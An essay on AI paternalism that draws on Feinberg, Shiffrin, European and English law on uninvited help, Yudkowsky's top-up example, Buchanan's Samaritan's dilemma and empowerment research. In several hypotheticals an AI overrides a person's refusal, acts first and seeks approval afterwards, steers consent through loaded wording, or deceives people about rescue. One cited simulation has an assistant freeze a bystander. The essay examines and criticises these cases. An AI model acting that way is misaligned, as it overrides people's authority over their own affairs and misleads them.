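The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg begins *Legal Paternalism* (1971) with parents, who justify telling their children what to eat and when to sleep by saying that "daddy knows best". If knowing best were enough to justify this, a state that knew its citizens' interests better than they did could treat them the same way. A capable AI would know people's interests better than they do far more often than a government department does.

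Feinberg did not think that knowing what is best for a person was enough to justify interfering with his choices. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) quotes his rule that the state may prevent conduct that harms only the person himself if the conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or if the state has to step in temporarily to find out whether it is. Feinberg's later theory of the criminal law kept this limit. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains that, in his view, harm to which a person voluntarily consents is never a good reason for a criminal prohibition meant to prevent it. This is the basis of his distinction between soft paternalism, which he accepted, and hard paternalism, which he rejected.

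Soft paternalism has few opponents, and *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws*, an article on how to define hard paternalism, calls it morally uncontroversial. Someone who sprinkles arsenic on his eggs, thinking it is salt, has not chosen to eat arsenic, so a person who grabs his arm helps him do what he meant to do. Feinberg also thought that the greater the risk and the harder the harm would be to undo, the more voluntary a choice should have to be. A man sending his life savings abroad should therefore expect more questions than a man buying a poorly made sofa.

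An AI that knows far more than people do could regard nearly all their choices as ignorant. Asimov's robots reasoned this way about the technician who might forget the time. If a choice counted as voluntary only when the person knew everything the AI knew, soft paternalism would permit almost anything that hard paternalism does. To avoid this, the standard has to be the understanding that people ordinarily expect of one another. The AI can also tell the person what it knows, after which their earlier ignorance gives it no reason to stop them.

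Someone may still have to decide whether the swindler's victim has understood the evidence. He might be drunk, or so infatuated that he falls under Mill's exception for people too absorbed to reflect. If the AI decides, it could treat his refusal to believe the warning as proof that he is under the swindler's influence, and by that reasoning any refusal of help would show a need for it. Feinberg's principle still works with a better judge only if disagreeing with the judge does not count as a failure to understand. It would be safer still if someone other than the rescuer made the decision.

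### Taking over someone's judgement

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin defines paternalism by the helper's reason for acting. On her account, one person treats another paternalistically when she substitutes her own judgement or agency for the other's, on a matter that is properly the other's to control, because she thinks hers is likely to be better. This can happen through an omission, and it need not be for the other person's good. An AI would meet the definition if it replanted a widow's rose garden to benefit bees because it thought its ideas about gardens were better than hers, even if this did nothing for her welfare.

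Of the arguments considered here, Shiffrin's is weakened least when the AI really does judge better. Her definition already assumes that the helper believes their own judgement is better, and it applies whether or not they are right. The offence is a failure to respect the other person's capacity to judge or act, or their authority over their own affairs. If the helper is right, doubting the person's capacity might be less insulting, since someone who cannot recognise a forged bank statement is not wronged by a person who notices that they can't. But their authority over their own affairs does not depend on skill. Most patients accept that a surgeon knows more about their gallbladder than they do, but they would still be outraged if the surgeon removed it without their consent.

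The definition also separates actions that look the same to the person affected. A bank's AI might freeze the man's payment because it distrusts his judgement, or because the bank refuses to pass money to thieves. Only the first reason would make the freeze paternalistic. Shiffrin uses similar reasoning to defend courts that decline to enforce grossly unfair contracts. A court may not want to assist exploitation, which need not imply that the exploited party can't look after himself. She is stricter than Kant here, though, because she holds that refusing to help can also be paternalistic if the helper refuses because he thinks he knows better.

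This makes her test hard to apply to companies, which can find a reason of their own for almost any refusal. It may be harder still to apply to an AI, since philosophers disagree about whether a trained system acts for reasons. The designers' reasons are easier to establish, because designers write specifications and discuss them in meetings. The definition also does not settle how much harm a person must be facing before a helper may insult him in this way. Shiffrin does not claim that paternalism is always wrong, and a man who would otherwise lose his house might reasonably think the insult was minor by comparison.

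### How European lawyers turned the view into rules

Lawyers have had to be more exact, because people who repair an absent neighbour's roof often want to be repaid. Jansen (2012), in *Management of Another's Affairs without a Mandate (Negotiorum Gestio)*, traces this area of law to Rome, where friends, and patrons and their clients, had a social duty to look after one another's affairs. Typical cases were repairing someone's dilapidated house or bringing a lawsuit on his behalf without being asked. The earliest claims were against the helper, who had to account for what he had done, hand over what he had received and pay for mismanagement. Helpers could recover their expenses only later.

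From the 18th century, lawyers on the Continent increasingly pictured the helper as someone acting in an emergency. They explained his rights by a fictitious contract to which the person helped would presumably have agreed. Jansen concludes that nobody has to tolerate interference in his affairs that is useful but not strictly necessary. Austria's civil code starts from the principle that meddling in another person's affairs is normally unlawful. Lawyers have discussed the case of somebody who buys a stamp for a collector without being asked. An AI would constantly come across similar opportunities, such as cheaper electricity, better seats and unclaimed refunds.

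The fullest modern statement of the rules is in the Draft Common Frame of Reference, which von Bar, Clive and colleagues published in *Principles, Definitions and Model Rules of European Private Law* (2009) as a possible model for European law. They stress that it is an academic text that no parliament or government approved. Book V deals with "benevolent intervention in another's affairs". It applies when someone, the intervener, acts mainly to benefit another person, the principal, and either the intervener has a reasonable ground for acting or the principal approves the act afterwards without undue delay.

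Book V specifies when an intervener lacks a reasonable ground for acting, but does not list good grounds. An intervener lacks a reasonable ground if he has a reasonable opportunity to discover the principal's wishes and does not take it, or if he knows, or ought to know, that the principal does not want the intervention. The rules make no exception for foolish wishes, and it does not help an intervener to show that he understood the principal's interests better than the principal did.

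An intervener with a reasonable ground must take reasonable care. He must do what he knows or can reasonably assume the principal would want. As far as is possible and reasonable, he must inform the principal and ask for consent before going further. He may not stop halfway without good reason, since leaving a roof half repaired can be worse than not starting. Afterwards he must promptly report and account for what he did, and hand over anything he obtained. The duties to inform and report conflict with Kant's advice to help in secret.

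In return, the principal must cover the intervener's reasonable expenses. Someone who intervenes as part of their profession can also charge a reasonable fee, though Jansen reports that French and German judges have become warier of such fees. This was partly because of a series of cases in which doctors gave patients treatment they did not want and researchers traced dead people's heirs without being asked.

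One exception allows an intervener to ignore the principal's wishes in order to perform a duty that the principal owes to someone else, when an overriding public interest urgently requires it. If a father leaves his child without food and a neighbour feeds the child, the father is the principal, and his objection does not defeat the neighbour's claim. Because the exception covers only duties owed to others, it does not let anyone override an adult who refuses help for himself.

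Book V also excludes interveners who act under a contract with the principal, have other legal authority to act without the principal's consent, or owe a third party a duty to act. Many AI rescuers would fall outside it for one of these reasons. A contract would govern an AI that the owner had hired. If an insurer was paying a company to have its AI act, the company would owe that duty to the insurer. A parliament could also authorise a rescuer to act without consent, and any limits would then have to come from the statute.

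The requirement that the intervener act mainly for the principal's benefit may exclude others. Värv (2008), in *The Draft Common Frame of Reference's Regulation of Unjustified Enrichment*, tests it on an Estonian case in which a couple built an extension onto the house of one partner's aunt, intending to live there themselves. It is hard to say whether they acted mainly for the aunt or for themselves, and Värv suspects that judges would find the test too ambivalent. Under Estonian law, even a partial wish to benefit the other person is enough. The same difficulty would arise if a company had its AI rescue people partly out of concern for them and partly to keep them as customers.

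Jansen criticises the doctrine on which the drafters based these rules. Book V covers only interveners who had a good ground for acting or won approval later, so it imposes no duty to report or account on someone who simply ignored the principal's wishes. Older law often did, and Jansen thinks this was sensible because people need more protection from a selfish meddler than from a well-meaning friend. Värv explains that the law of unjustified enrichment still governs most of what the two owe each other in such cases, and another part of the draft by von Bar and colleagues gives people a claim for damage to their property, liberty or privacy. But before making such a claim, a person whose affairs an AI has rearranged without permission may need to learn what it did, which a duty to report would have made easier.

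### Officious helpers and a card in a purse

English judges dealt with the same problem by refusing to make people pay for help they had not asked for. In *Falcke v Scottish Imperial Insurance* (1886), a man had paid a premium to stop a life insurance policy from lapsing, and he asked to be repaid out of the policy before others who had a claim on it. The Court of Appeal refused. Lord Justice Bowen said that "liabilities are not to be forced upon people behind their backs", any more than one can give a man a benefit against his will. He made an exception for people who save ships and cargo at sea.

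Lawyers came to call helpers like this "officious". Sheehan (2006), in *Negotiorum Gestio*, argues that the label makes English law look more hostile than it is. In his view, someone who intervenes properly can recover expenses and losses, and has a defence if the owner sues for an intentional wrong such as trespass, though not if the helper was careless. The House of Lords gave "officious" a fairly exact meaning in *Re F* (1989), a case about sterilising a woman who could not consent. Lord Goff said that necessity can justify helping someone only when it is not practicable to communicate with them and the helper does what a reasonable person would do in their best interests. It does not justify acting when a more appropriate person is available and willing, or against the known wishes of someone capable of forming them.

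English and Continental lawyers therefore disagree mostly about who pays. They agree much more about what a helper may do to someone who has refused help, and a Canadian case from the following year shows how far a court will go to uphold a refusal.

Georgette Malette arrived unconscious at an Ontario hospital after a car crash. A nurse found a card in her purse stating that she was a Jehovah's Witness and would not accept a blood transfusion under any circumstances. Dr David Shulman believed that she would die without blood and doubted whether the card still expressed her wishes, so he gave her a transfusion. She recovered, sued him for battery and won $20,000. In *Malette v Shulman* (1990), the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the award, although nobody showed that he had treated her carelessly and the transfusion may well have saved her life.

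Shulman's side argued that her refusal should not bind him, because he had had no chance to explain to her what it would mean in this emergency. The court rejected this argument and did not require a person to hear a doctor's explanation before refusing treatment. The ruling is stricter than Feinberg's rule might suggest, since a soft paternalist could have questioned whether she had foreseen this accident when she signed the card. It also leaves little room for rescuers to override a refusal because they are better informed, since Shulman had to pay damages even though he knew more than his patient about what was about to happen to her.

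### A burst pipe

On 14 January 2010, a gardener named David Puddephatt looked through the windows of his employer's English cottage and saw severe water damage. The tenant was away in London. According to the judgment in *Frasca-Judd v Golovina*, Puddephatt telephoned his employer, switched off the water at the mains and called her plumber. Few people would find fault with this, because he told the owner, did the one thing she was almost certain to want, and left the repair to someone she already used.

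Suppose instead that an AI notices the leak from a jump in the flow of water into an empty house. The owner is on a plane with her phone off. She has never dealt with the company that runs the AI, and the company has no duty to act. The AI can close a valve in the street and send for a plumber.

Under Book V, the AI has a reasonable ground for acting, because it cannot discover her wishes for some hours and hardly anyone wants their house to fill with water. The rules refer to persons, so the company would presumably count as the intervener. It must make sure that the AI takes reasonable care, for instance by checking that closing the valve won't damage the boiler. The plumber should stop the leak and perhaps dry the floor, but the AI has no reason to assume that she wants a new bathroom. The AI should leave her a message straight away, and it must not send the plumber home while the pipe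 is in pieces. The company can recover the plumber's bill. Afterwards it must account to her for everything and hand over whatever it obtained. The duty to hand things over was presumably written with money and goods in mind, and it is unclear what it means for a video of the inside of her house.

In England, the company could probably defend itself against a trespass claim. It is less certain whether the company could make her pay the plumber, because Falcke conflicts with Sheehan's reading of the later cases.

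If the owner's plane lands while the plumber is on his way, the AI should tell her and ask before he starts work. If she could have answered from the beginning, the AI should have asked her first, and a company that skipped the question would have no reasonable ground for acting, even if she would have said yes. The AI may still be justified in closing the valve while her phone rings, because water does damage by the minute, she can easily have the valve reopened, and an opportunity to ask is only reasonable if there is time for an answer. Calling in a stranger to take up her floorboards is harder to undo and can wait until she answers.

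Finally, suppose she says no. The builders may be demolishing the house on Monday, her brother may have a key and be five minutes away, or she may not be able to bear having strangers in her bedroom. She may also give no reason. In any of these cases, the AI has no reasonable ground to act, however certain it is about the damage, and it should leave the water running. If she refuses after the plumber has opened the pipe, that is surely a good reason for him to stop, though he should leave things no more dangerous than he found them.

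The owner's refusal covers only her own home. If water is coming through the ceiling of the flat below, the neighbour has wishes too, and Mill's protection for conduct that concerns only oneself no longer applies. Under Book V, the company might argue that it was performing the owner's duty to the neighbour. It would have to show an overriding public interest, which would be easier if the water were reaching the building's electrical supply than if it were only staining a carpet.

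Book V also has a loophole. If the AI shuts off the water against the owner's orders, and she comes home, sees the dry floor and thanks it, her approval brings the act within Book V. A human who meddles this way risks not being thanked, but an AI that could predict who would be grateful would be right nearly every time, and could make a habit of acting first and getting approval afterwards. Shiffrin would still call this paternalistic, because the owner's later gratitude does not change the AI's reason for overriding her.

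### When asking is easy

Under each of these rules, the helper's best excuse is that he could not ask. A ship's captain in a foreign port could make bargains for the cargo's owners because no letter would reach them in time. As communications improved, this excuse applied less often. In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), a railway company sold a delayed consignment of tomatoes that were going bad, and the Court of Appeal held it liable because it could have contacted the owner first. An AI that can immediately message almost anyone in their own language could rarely use the excuse, so Book V's test of a "reasonable opportunity" comes close to giving it a plain duty to ask.

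The duty to find out what a person wants would be strictest for help that is useful but not urgent. An AI that finds a collector's missing stamp, or a cheaper tariff for his electricity, has time to ask whether he wants it. A human friend might buy the stamp without asking because the sale was closing and the collector was out, but an AI would need an unusual reason for not sending him a photograph first.

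Some people cannot answer when asked what help they want, such as unconscious patients, small children and people in delirium. Helpers then have to rely on earlier instructions or a reasonable guess. For others, being asked would be dangerous, as for a woman whose violent husband reads her messages.

An AI should act on a prediction of the owner's wishes only when nobody can reach her. Book V requires the intervener to discover the principal's wishes but does not say that he must do it by asking. A company might therefore claim that its AI has discovered the owner's wish if it can predict with 99 per cent accuracy that she would want the valve closed. But if somebody can reach her, the prediction replaces her decision with the AI's opinion of what she would decide, and Kant's remark that people decide for themselves what belongs to their happiness applies directly. Prediction also requires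 the AI to know a great deal about her, which she may not want. The separate duty to seek consent to further acts suggests that the drafters did not intend a good guess to be enough.

An AI could also ask too many questions. If it noticed forty small risks a day and asked about each, it would follow people's wishes but exasperate them. People could avoid this by giving general instructions, as some already do when they opt in to crisis alerts. A homeowner could tell the AI to close the valve for any leak, to call her before letting anyone in, and never to mention her diet. Mill would put one limit on such instructions. He thought that nobody could validly sell himself into slavery, because "it is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom", and an instruction to manage her affairs forever, whatever she said later, would come close to that.

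Asking respects people's wishes only if the question is fair. An AI trying to send the plumber could ask the owner whether she would like to save her home, or whether a stranger may enter her bedroom and take up the floor. It could probably predict which wording would get a yes. The law on misleading advice gives her some protection against false statements, but very little against skilful wording.

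A refusal given in advance would also reach an AI more reliably than it reaches a doctor. Georgette Malette's doctor learned of her card because a nurse happened to look in her purse. An AI could store a refusal for everyone who wanted to record one and check it before acting, so a company whose AI overrode a recorded refusal would have little basis for claiming that nobody had seen it.

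## The case that constant help weakens a person's control over their own life

A person can agree to every rescue and still find that little in their life depends on what they do. A man whose AI recovers his lost money overnight would have this problem even if he had asked for the service and could cancel it at any time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, discusses this worry in his blog post *Free to Optimize* (2009). He describes living by one's own strength as pushing the future towards the outcomes one prefers. A helper pushes the same future in roughly the same direction. Human helpers cannot foresee every consequence of a person's actions, so they leave that person plenty of room to shape the future, but an AI far more capable than any human might leave none.

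People have little experience of a helper that can predict and steer them in fine detail. The nearest thing is a parent, who cannot do this. Even so, Yudkowsky thinks some parents help so much that their children never become strong. A child with a hundred-million-dollar trust fund still has things to do, but may not have enough reason to do them.

He warns that help can be so strong that outcomes no longer depend on a person's choices, and that it can seem so reliable that the person stops trying. Either can happen without the other. Someone with a secret rescuer might work hard for forty years without affecting the outcome, and someone who wrongly expects a rescue might give up when the outcome depends on their effort.

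### The top-up and the flat grant

In Yudkowsky's example, an AI aims to ensure that a person gets at least $1,000,000. It predicts that they will earn $999,750 if left alone, so it gives them $250 and leaves, and they earn the rest. Another AI with the same aim gives the person $1,000,000 at the start. They still earn their $999,750 and end up with $1,999,750.

Call the person's own earnings y, the guaranteed minimum F and the flat grant G. The top-up leaves the person with max(F, y), meaning whichever of the two is larger. The flat grant leaves them with y + G. With F and G both at $1,000,000, the policies give these results:

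| Person earns (y) | Total with the top-up, max(F, y) | Total with the flat grant, y + G |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 | $2,500,000 |

With the top-up, an extra dollar of earnings adds nothing to a person's total until they pass the minimum, while with the flat grant it always adds a dollar. By working rather than doing nothing, the person in the example ends up with $999,750 more under the grant but no more under the top-up. The grant is 4,000 times larger than the $250, yet it leaves the person in control of how much they end up with.

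The formulas also show that a top-up does not reduce everyone's control. Someone who would earn $1,500,000 anyway is unaffected, and a low minimum would affect few people. The loss becomes serious when a rescuer sets high minimums for many parts of life at once, such as income, health and friendships. Governments already use both formulas. A welfare benefit that shrinks by a dollar for every dollar earned works like the top-up, and an unconditional basic income works like the grant.

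The flat grant does less to reduce the risk that people stop trying, because it works like a small trust fund. Each dollar a person earns still makes them a dollar richer, but someone who already has a million dollars may not care much about earning another dollar.

### Whether the helper's reasoning matters

The top-up formula is based on the assumption that the AI would have given more if the person were going to earn less. Yudkowsky imagines a critic who rejects this assumption and argues that the person did control the outcome, because the AI handed over $250 and left, and the person would have had $250 if they had then done nothing.

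Yudkowsky's reply draws on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a very accurate predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box and leave a smaller prize behind. Yudkowsky would take only the closed box, because he thinks his decision settles what the predictor foresaw. In the same way, he thinks, the AI would have given the full million to a person who decided to be idle. Readers who reject this reasoning can suppose instead that the AI waits until the end of the year and then makes up any shortfall. An always-present AI rescuer could do this, and the person's work would then make no difference, whatever one believes about prediction.

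A harder objection concerns an AI that gives the person $1,000,000 because it wants them to finish with exactly $1,999,750. Yudkowsky thinks this AI takes away control, even though it gives the same sum as the flat-grant AI and the person does the same work and ends up equally rich. His critic objects that the value of help then depends on the exact algorithm the helper used to choose it, which seems a strange thing to care about and a hard one for a helper to get right. Yudkowsky answers that people sometimes care how they reach a result as well as whether they reach it. Someone trying to make their own way in the world has reason to care how they succeed, whereas someone trying to cure cancer shouldn't mind who finds the cure.

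A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested a simpler answer, that what matters is how the AI would have acted if the person had worked more or less hard. An AI aiming at exactly $1,999,750 would have given more to an idler and less to a harder worker, so the total would have been the same either way. The flat-grant AI would have given everyone the same amount. The two AIs act alike in the actual case but follow different policies, and an auditor could discover this by testing them on other cases, without knowing how either one reasons. Another commenter added that outcomes should differ in proportion to the difference in effort.

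This repair answers most of the objection but leaves open how to describe the outcome. A third commenter pointed out that the person with the top-up still chooses between working and being idle, which are very different lives even if they end with the same bank balance. So control over money is only one part of control over a life. The top-up would matter less to someone who worked for pleasure than to someone who worked to get rich.

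The person may also never notice the loss. The philosopher Toby Ord asked in the comments whether two people in the same state of mind could have different amounts of what Yudkowsky calls fun. Yudkowsky said they could, because by "fun" he meant a good life, not a feeling, and people want to steer their lives rather than merely believe they do. Anyone who thinks only experiences matter will see nothing wrong with a top-up that stays secret.

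### The helper who cannot refuse

Economists have studied how people respond when they can count on help. James Buchanan's *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (1975, republished in 2025) describes a game in which a helper decides whether to give and a recipient decides how hard to work. Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* reproduces Buchanan's payoffs for the version in which the helper has already made it known that she wants to help. Each cell ranks the outcome first for the helper and then for the recipient, with 4 as the best.

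| | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
|---|---|---|
| **Helper gives** | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| **Helper refuses** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The helper does better by giving help no matter what the recipient does, getting 4 rather than 2 if the recipient works and 3 rather than 1 if he works less. The recipient can see that help will come, so he prefers to work less, which gets him 4 rather than 3. The game therefore settles at 3 for the helper and 4 for the recipient, although the helper would have liked him to work.

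Suppose the helper announces that she will give only if he works. If he believes her, he works, because working gets him a payoff of 3 and idling without help gets him 1. But if he idles anyway, she gets 1 by refusing and still gets 3 by giving. He knows she would give in, so her announcement doesn't change what he does. If she could bind herself to refuse, he would work and she would never have to carry out the threat.

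Buchanan thought refusing to help took what he called strategic courage. As an article on the economics site ProMarket explains, the helper has to watch someone suffer now so that both will be better off later, and Buchanan thought modern people had become too soft to do it. A robot under Asimov's First Law could not refuse, and people would know that, whereas a human helper can at least leave them unsure whether help will come.

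Buchanan's other version of the game is closer to emergency rescue. In this passive version, as Sescon describes it, the helper wants to give only if the recipient works less, and the recipient wants to work only if no help is coming. The game can settle with the recipient working and the helper staying away, or with the recipient idling and the helper stepping in. A rescuer that always waits for need to appear lets the recipient act first, so a recipient who would rather idle and be helped can neglect his affairs until the rescuer has to act.

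The recipient in Buchanan's first game gets his favourite outcome, so the game does not show that constant help harms him. The helper is the dissatisfied party, but according to *Altruism and Strategic Courage*, altruism alone does not make her so. She must also dislike helping someone who makes no effort in return. *Sado-Masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* finds that once the helper is altruistic enough, both parties are content with the outcome and it is efficient, meaning that neither could do better without the other doing worse. An AI that did not mind helping people who make no effort would therefore not face the dilemma.

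The payoffs alone don't show that the recipient of constant help loses something, so critics need a separate claim about the value of effort. They might say, with Mill, that people's powers weaken without use, which experiments on effort, skill and dependence could partly test. Or they might say that people who choose ease in a given year often regret it after a decade of such choices.

Sescon also shows that the dilemma arises only when help replaces effort. He imagines a farming family that works four hours a day on a small plot and grows slightly less food than it needs. If a donor supplies just the missing food, the family still works four hours. If the donor supplies more, they might work two. If they have more land and the donor gives them a small tractor and some training, they might work eight, because each hour now produces more. Without the extra land, they might rent out the tractor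 and work less.

In Yudkowsky's terms, the tractor and training raise what the family gains from each hour of work, which neither the top-up nor the flat grant does. An AI that taught the man to check who owned a bank account would help in this way. In data from Philippine households, Sescon found that gifts and money sent by relatives generally went with shorter working hours, but among people who worked the longest hours, more help went with more work.

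A helper can also avoid the dilemma by setting the terms in advance. In Buchanan's basic game, the order of moves makes no difference because the helper can only give or refuse. Sescon finds that a helper who can choose the amount does better by fixing it at the start, at a level that leaves the recipient reason to keep working. *Samaritan versus rotten kid*, by Dijkstra, shows that moving first lets an altruist reach her best outcome only if a marginal change in what a recipient does has no effect on anyone else's payoff. That condition is more plausible for a man's exercise routine than for his driving, which can endanger others.

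Sescon describes a common remedy in which public rules cut off help if the recipient breaks the conditions, and an agent has orders to apply those rules. An AI could be an unusually reliable agent, but also a frightening one, since a helper that can stick to a refusal can let someone go hungry. The helper could instead bluff, saying that no rescue will come and then rescuing people anyway. This seems kinder, but Yudkowsky notes that it did not work well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, successive chairs of the US Federal Reserve. A very capable AI might deceive people more successfully, but he objects that they would then be wrong about how much control they had over their own lives.

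### Empowerment as a measure of control

Some AI researchers have tried to turn control into a number that a computer can calculate. They call it empowerment, and it measures how much an agent's actions can affect what the agent later observes. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open, because it gives them another option. The formula is:

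E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), with the maximum over all probability distributions p(a)

Here s is the current situation, A is the action or sequence of actions, and S′ is the situation afterwards. The mutual information I is the number of bits someone could learn about S′ from knowing A. Because the formula takes the maximum, it measures what the agent could do and not what it usually does. If every action has one definite result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations the agent can reach.

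A person in the middle of an empty grid who can stay put or step north, south, east or west can reach five squares, so their empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner they can reach three squares, for about 1.6 bits. If they are walled in on all sides, they can reach only their own square, and their empowerment is zero. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death.

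The measure captures much of what Yudkowsky disliked about the top-up. Suppose a person can choose among four levels of effort that earn $0, $250,000, $500,000 or $750,000. With the flat grant, the four choices lead to four different totals, which gives log₂ 4, or 2 bits. With the top-up, they all lead to $1,000,000, which gives log₂ 1, or 0 bits.

But empowerment doesn't measure how much the differences between outcomes matter. An AI that topped everyone up to $1,000,000 and then added one cent for each level of effort would score the full 2 bits. Most workers would not accept this, nor would the commenter who wanted outcomes to vary in proportion to effort.

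Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that this flaw can lead an assistant to make a very bad choice. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One assistant blocks all four goals but lets the person flip any of seven switches unrelated to those goals. The person has eight options at each step, including doing nothing, so their empowerment over three steps is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. The other assistant freezes the switches and lets the person reach any goal. The person can reach one of four goals at one of three times, or reach none, which makes 13 possible histories and an empowerment of about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore act like the first one and block every goal.

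Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure of how likely a person would be to reach each goal on a list if they tried. This measure fixes the problem with the switches but does not detect every top-up. If the goal is to have at least $1,000,000, a person whom the AI tops up is certain to reach it, so the measure gives the highest possible score even though trying made no difference. Another statistic in the same paper does better by comparing how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing with how often they would achieve a goal picked at random. Suppose there are four goals. If an AI delivered all four to everybody, both rates would be 100 per cent and the statistic would be zero. If people got only the goal they pursued, the rates would be 100 and 25 per cent and the statistic would be 2 bits. A company could estimate both rates from its records if it knew what its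 users were trying to do.

The control people could have also differs from the control they exercise. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) calls these potential and effective empowerment. Effective empowerment drops the maximum from the formula and uses the agent's actual behavior. A man who has stopped trying because he expects a rescue may have high potential empowerment and almost no effective empowerment. But effective empowerment depends on variation in what people do, so it can also be zero for someone who pursues a single goal with complete determination and never varies their actions. This makes it an unreliable way to distinguish giving up from single-mindedness.

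### Training assistants to leave choices to people

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) used effective empowerment to train a programming assistant. Coding assistants often write a long block of code that goes wrong at one important point, and the programmer then has to find and fix the mistake. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that would write the routine parts and stop when a real decision came up.

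Researchers took existing programs, cut each off at a random point, and had a language model estimate how predictable the following text was. They then trained an assistant to write the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold. They reasoned that predictable text carries little information about where the program is going, so a programmer loses little control by letting the assistant write it.

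Eighteen people tried this assistant and an ordinary one without knowing which was which, and 78 per cent said they preferred the new one. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the ordinary assistant, and its suggestions were roughly half as long. People accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the ordinary assistant's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. In a separate test with another language model playing the programmer, the new method raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192 per cent over a baseline assistant. All the problems came from programming competitions, and nobody measured whether people had more control over the finished program.

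The results suggest that people can welcome a helper more when it does less. Ellis and colleagues propose going further and having assistants act for people whenever the person's next action is predictable. This would suit chores better than much of the rest of life. Predictability is a reasonable guide to which lines of code a programmer will not miss writing, but people often want to make predictable choices themselves. A man who telephones his sister every Sunday, for example, would not want an AI to make the call for him.

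Helping one person can also reduce somebody else's control. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated an assistant that moved boxes around a five-by-five grid to help a user while a bystander pursued their own goals. Depending on the assistant's abilities and training goal, the bystander had less effective empowerment with a trained assistant than with one that acted at random in 27 to 96 per cent of the 400 layouts generated.

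The highest rate came from an assistant that tried to work out the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps. It apparently treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander whenever they came near the user. An assistant with the same abilities that was trained to raise the user's empowerment produced the lowest rate, 27 per cent. Some of the harm came from doing nothing. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no use for that corner.

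The middling rates are hard to interpret because they come from a comparison with a random assistant, which may help or obstruct people by accident. The contrast between 27 and 96 per cent is more informative, since the layouts and abilities were the same and only the training goal changed. Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding an assistant equally for the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among the layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander, the equal reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

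An AI that tried to increase everyone's control would constantly have to trade one person's control against another's. If two people want the last appointment with a surgeon, giving either of them more control over their health gives the other less. Yang and colleagues say there is no correct set of weights for these trade-offs, so somebody would have to choose them.

### Better rules instead of rescues

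Yudkowsky suggests that a very capable AI could help by improving the rules of the world and otherwise leaving people alone. He took the idea from the legal practice of following precedent, which is partly meant to make the law predictable so that people can plan. Gravity makes no exceptions, so people learn how it works and build better aeroplanes instead of praying to be spared. He thinks people would pray to an AI that decided each case separately.

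Fixed rules would therefore solve the helper's problem in Buchanan's game, because nobody could gain by appearing helpless if help did not depend on how helpless they appeared. People could also still see how their actions affect their lives. One commenter made a similar point about unemployment benefits, preferring fixed payments for a fixed number of weeks to having an official decide what would be good for each claimant. Smith made the same objection to relief agencies in 1946.

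Commenters doubted that good rules could be simple. Unlike the law of gravity, a rule against accidental death would have to define an accident and distinguish a fall from a dive. One commenter feared living under rules so complicated that they amounted to the will of an alien mind. Yudkowsky replied that people need to understand only the rules, not the process that produced them, and that people can predict human judges because the judges think in similar ways to them. He conceded that modern legal systems fail his test, since no one can know all the regulations.

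Even a simple and stable rule can take away control. "Anyone with less than a million dollars receives the difference" is easy to understand and never changes, but under it, nothing people earn or spend below a million dollars affects how much they end up with. A rule protects people's control only if what they do still affects what they get. The strongest exception is probably a rule against preventable death, because a person who dies loses all control over what happens next. Rescuing drowning swimmers would preserve far more choices than it removed, unlike undoing every bad purchase, which would mostly remove them.

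Predictable rules also help people who want to exploit them. If every bank held large payments to a new account for a day, the man could plan around the delay and would have time to think. But the swindler could avoid the delay by asking for several small payments. An AI that judged each payment separately would be harder to fool, but the man would be less sure what he was allowed to do.

Yudkowsky did not propose to impose such rules himself. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he imagines a benevolent superintelligence that sets up a better-run world, fades into the background and vanishes once nobody needs it. But he says he would not be allowed to program this into an AI, because its values should come from what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, not from its programmers' opinions. If people on reflection preferred constant rescue, his principle would require the AI to provide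 it.

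## The case for accepting a powerful and benevolent rescuer

Some people say they would like constant rescue. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, said in 2015 that people want to be "the family pet and be taken care of all the time". Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, contrasts this remark with Sparrow's view that a pet with a kind owner is still a pet, and explains why it matters who is right. If the worst outcome of a flight is a crash that kills everyone, and the best is a hijacking that everyone survives, a traveller can decide to stay at home without knowing the odds of either. If life under a friendly AI is like the hijacking, people can likewise reject the whole project without knowing the odds, but if it is more like a safe landing, they still have to ask how likely the crash is.

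### Wanting a good God to exist

Luck points out that God would have more power than the AI that Sparrow objects to, and people would be even less able to check that power. He borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Such a God would also be perfectly good, since he would know which action was best and no irrational impulse would stop him from doing it.

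Luck then applies Sparrow's reasons to God. People would have no control over God, even if he were benevolent. He might consult them before sending a flood, but they could not overthrow him if they disliked his decision, and nobody could look him in the eye as an equal. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that there is no good God. But many people, including some who don't believe in God, would be glad if a good one existed, and Luck thinks they have to reject one of Sparrow's premises. He suggests rejecting the premise that people should want to be free, which he thinks needs a qualification.

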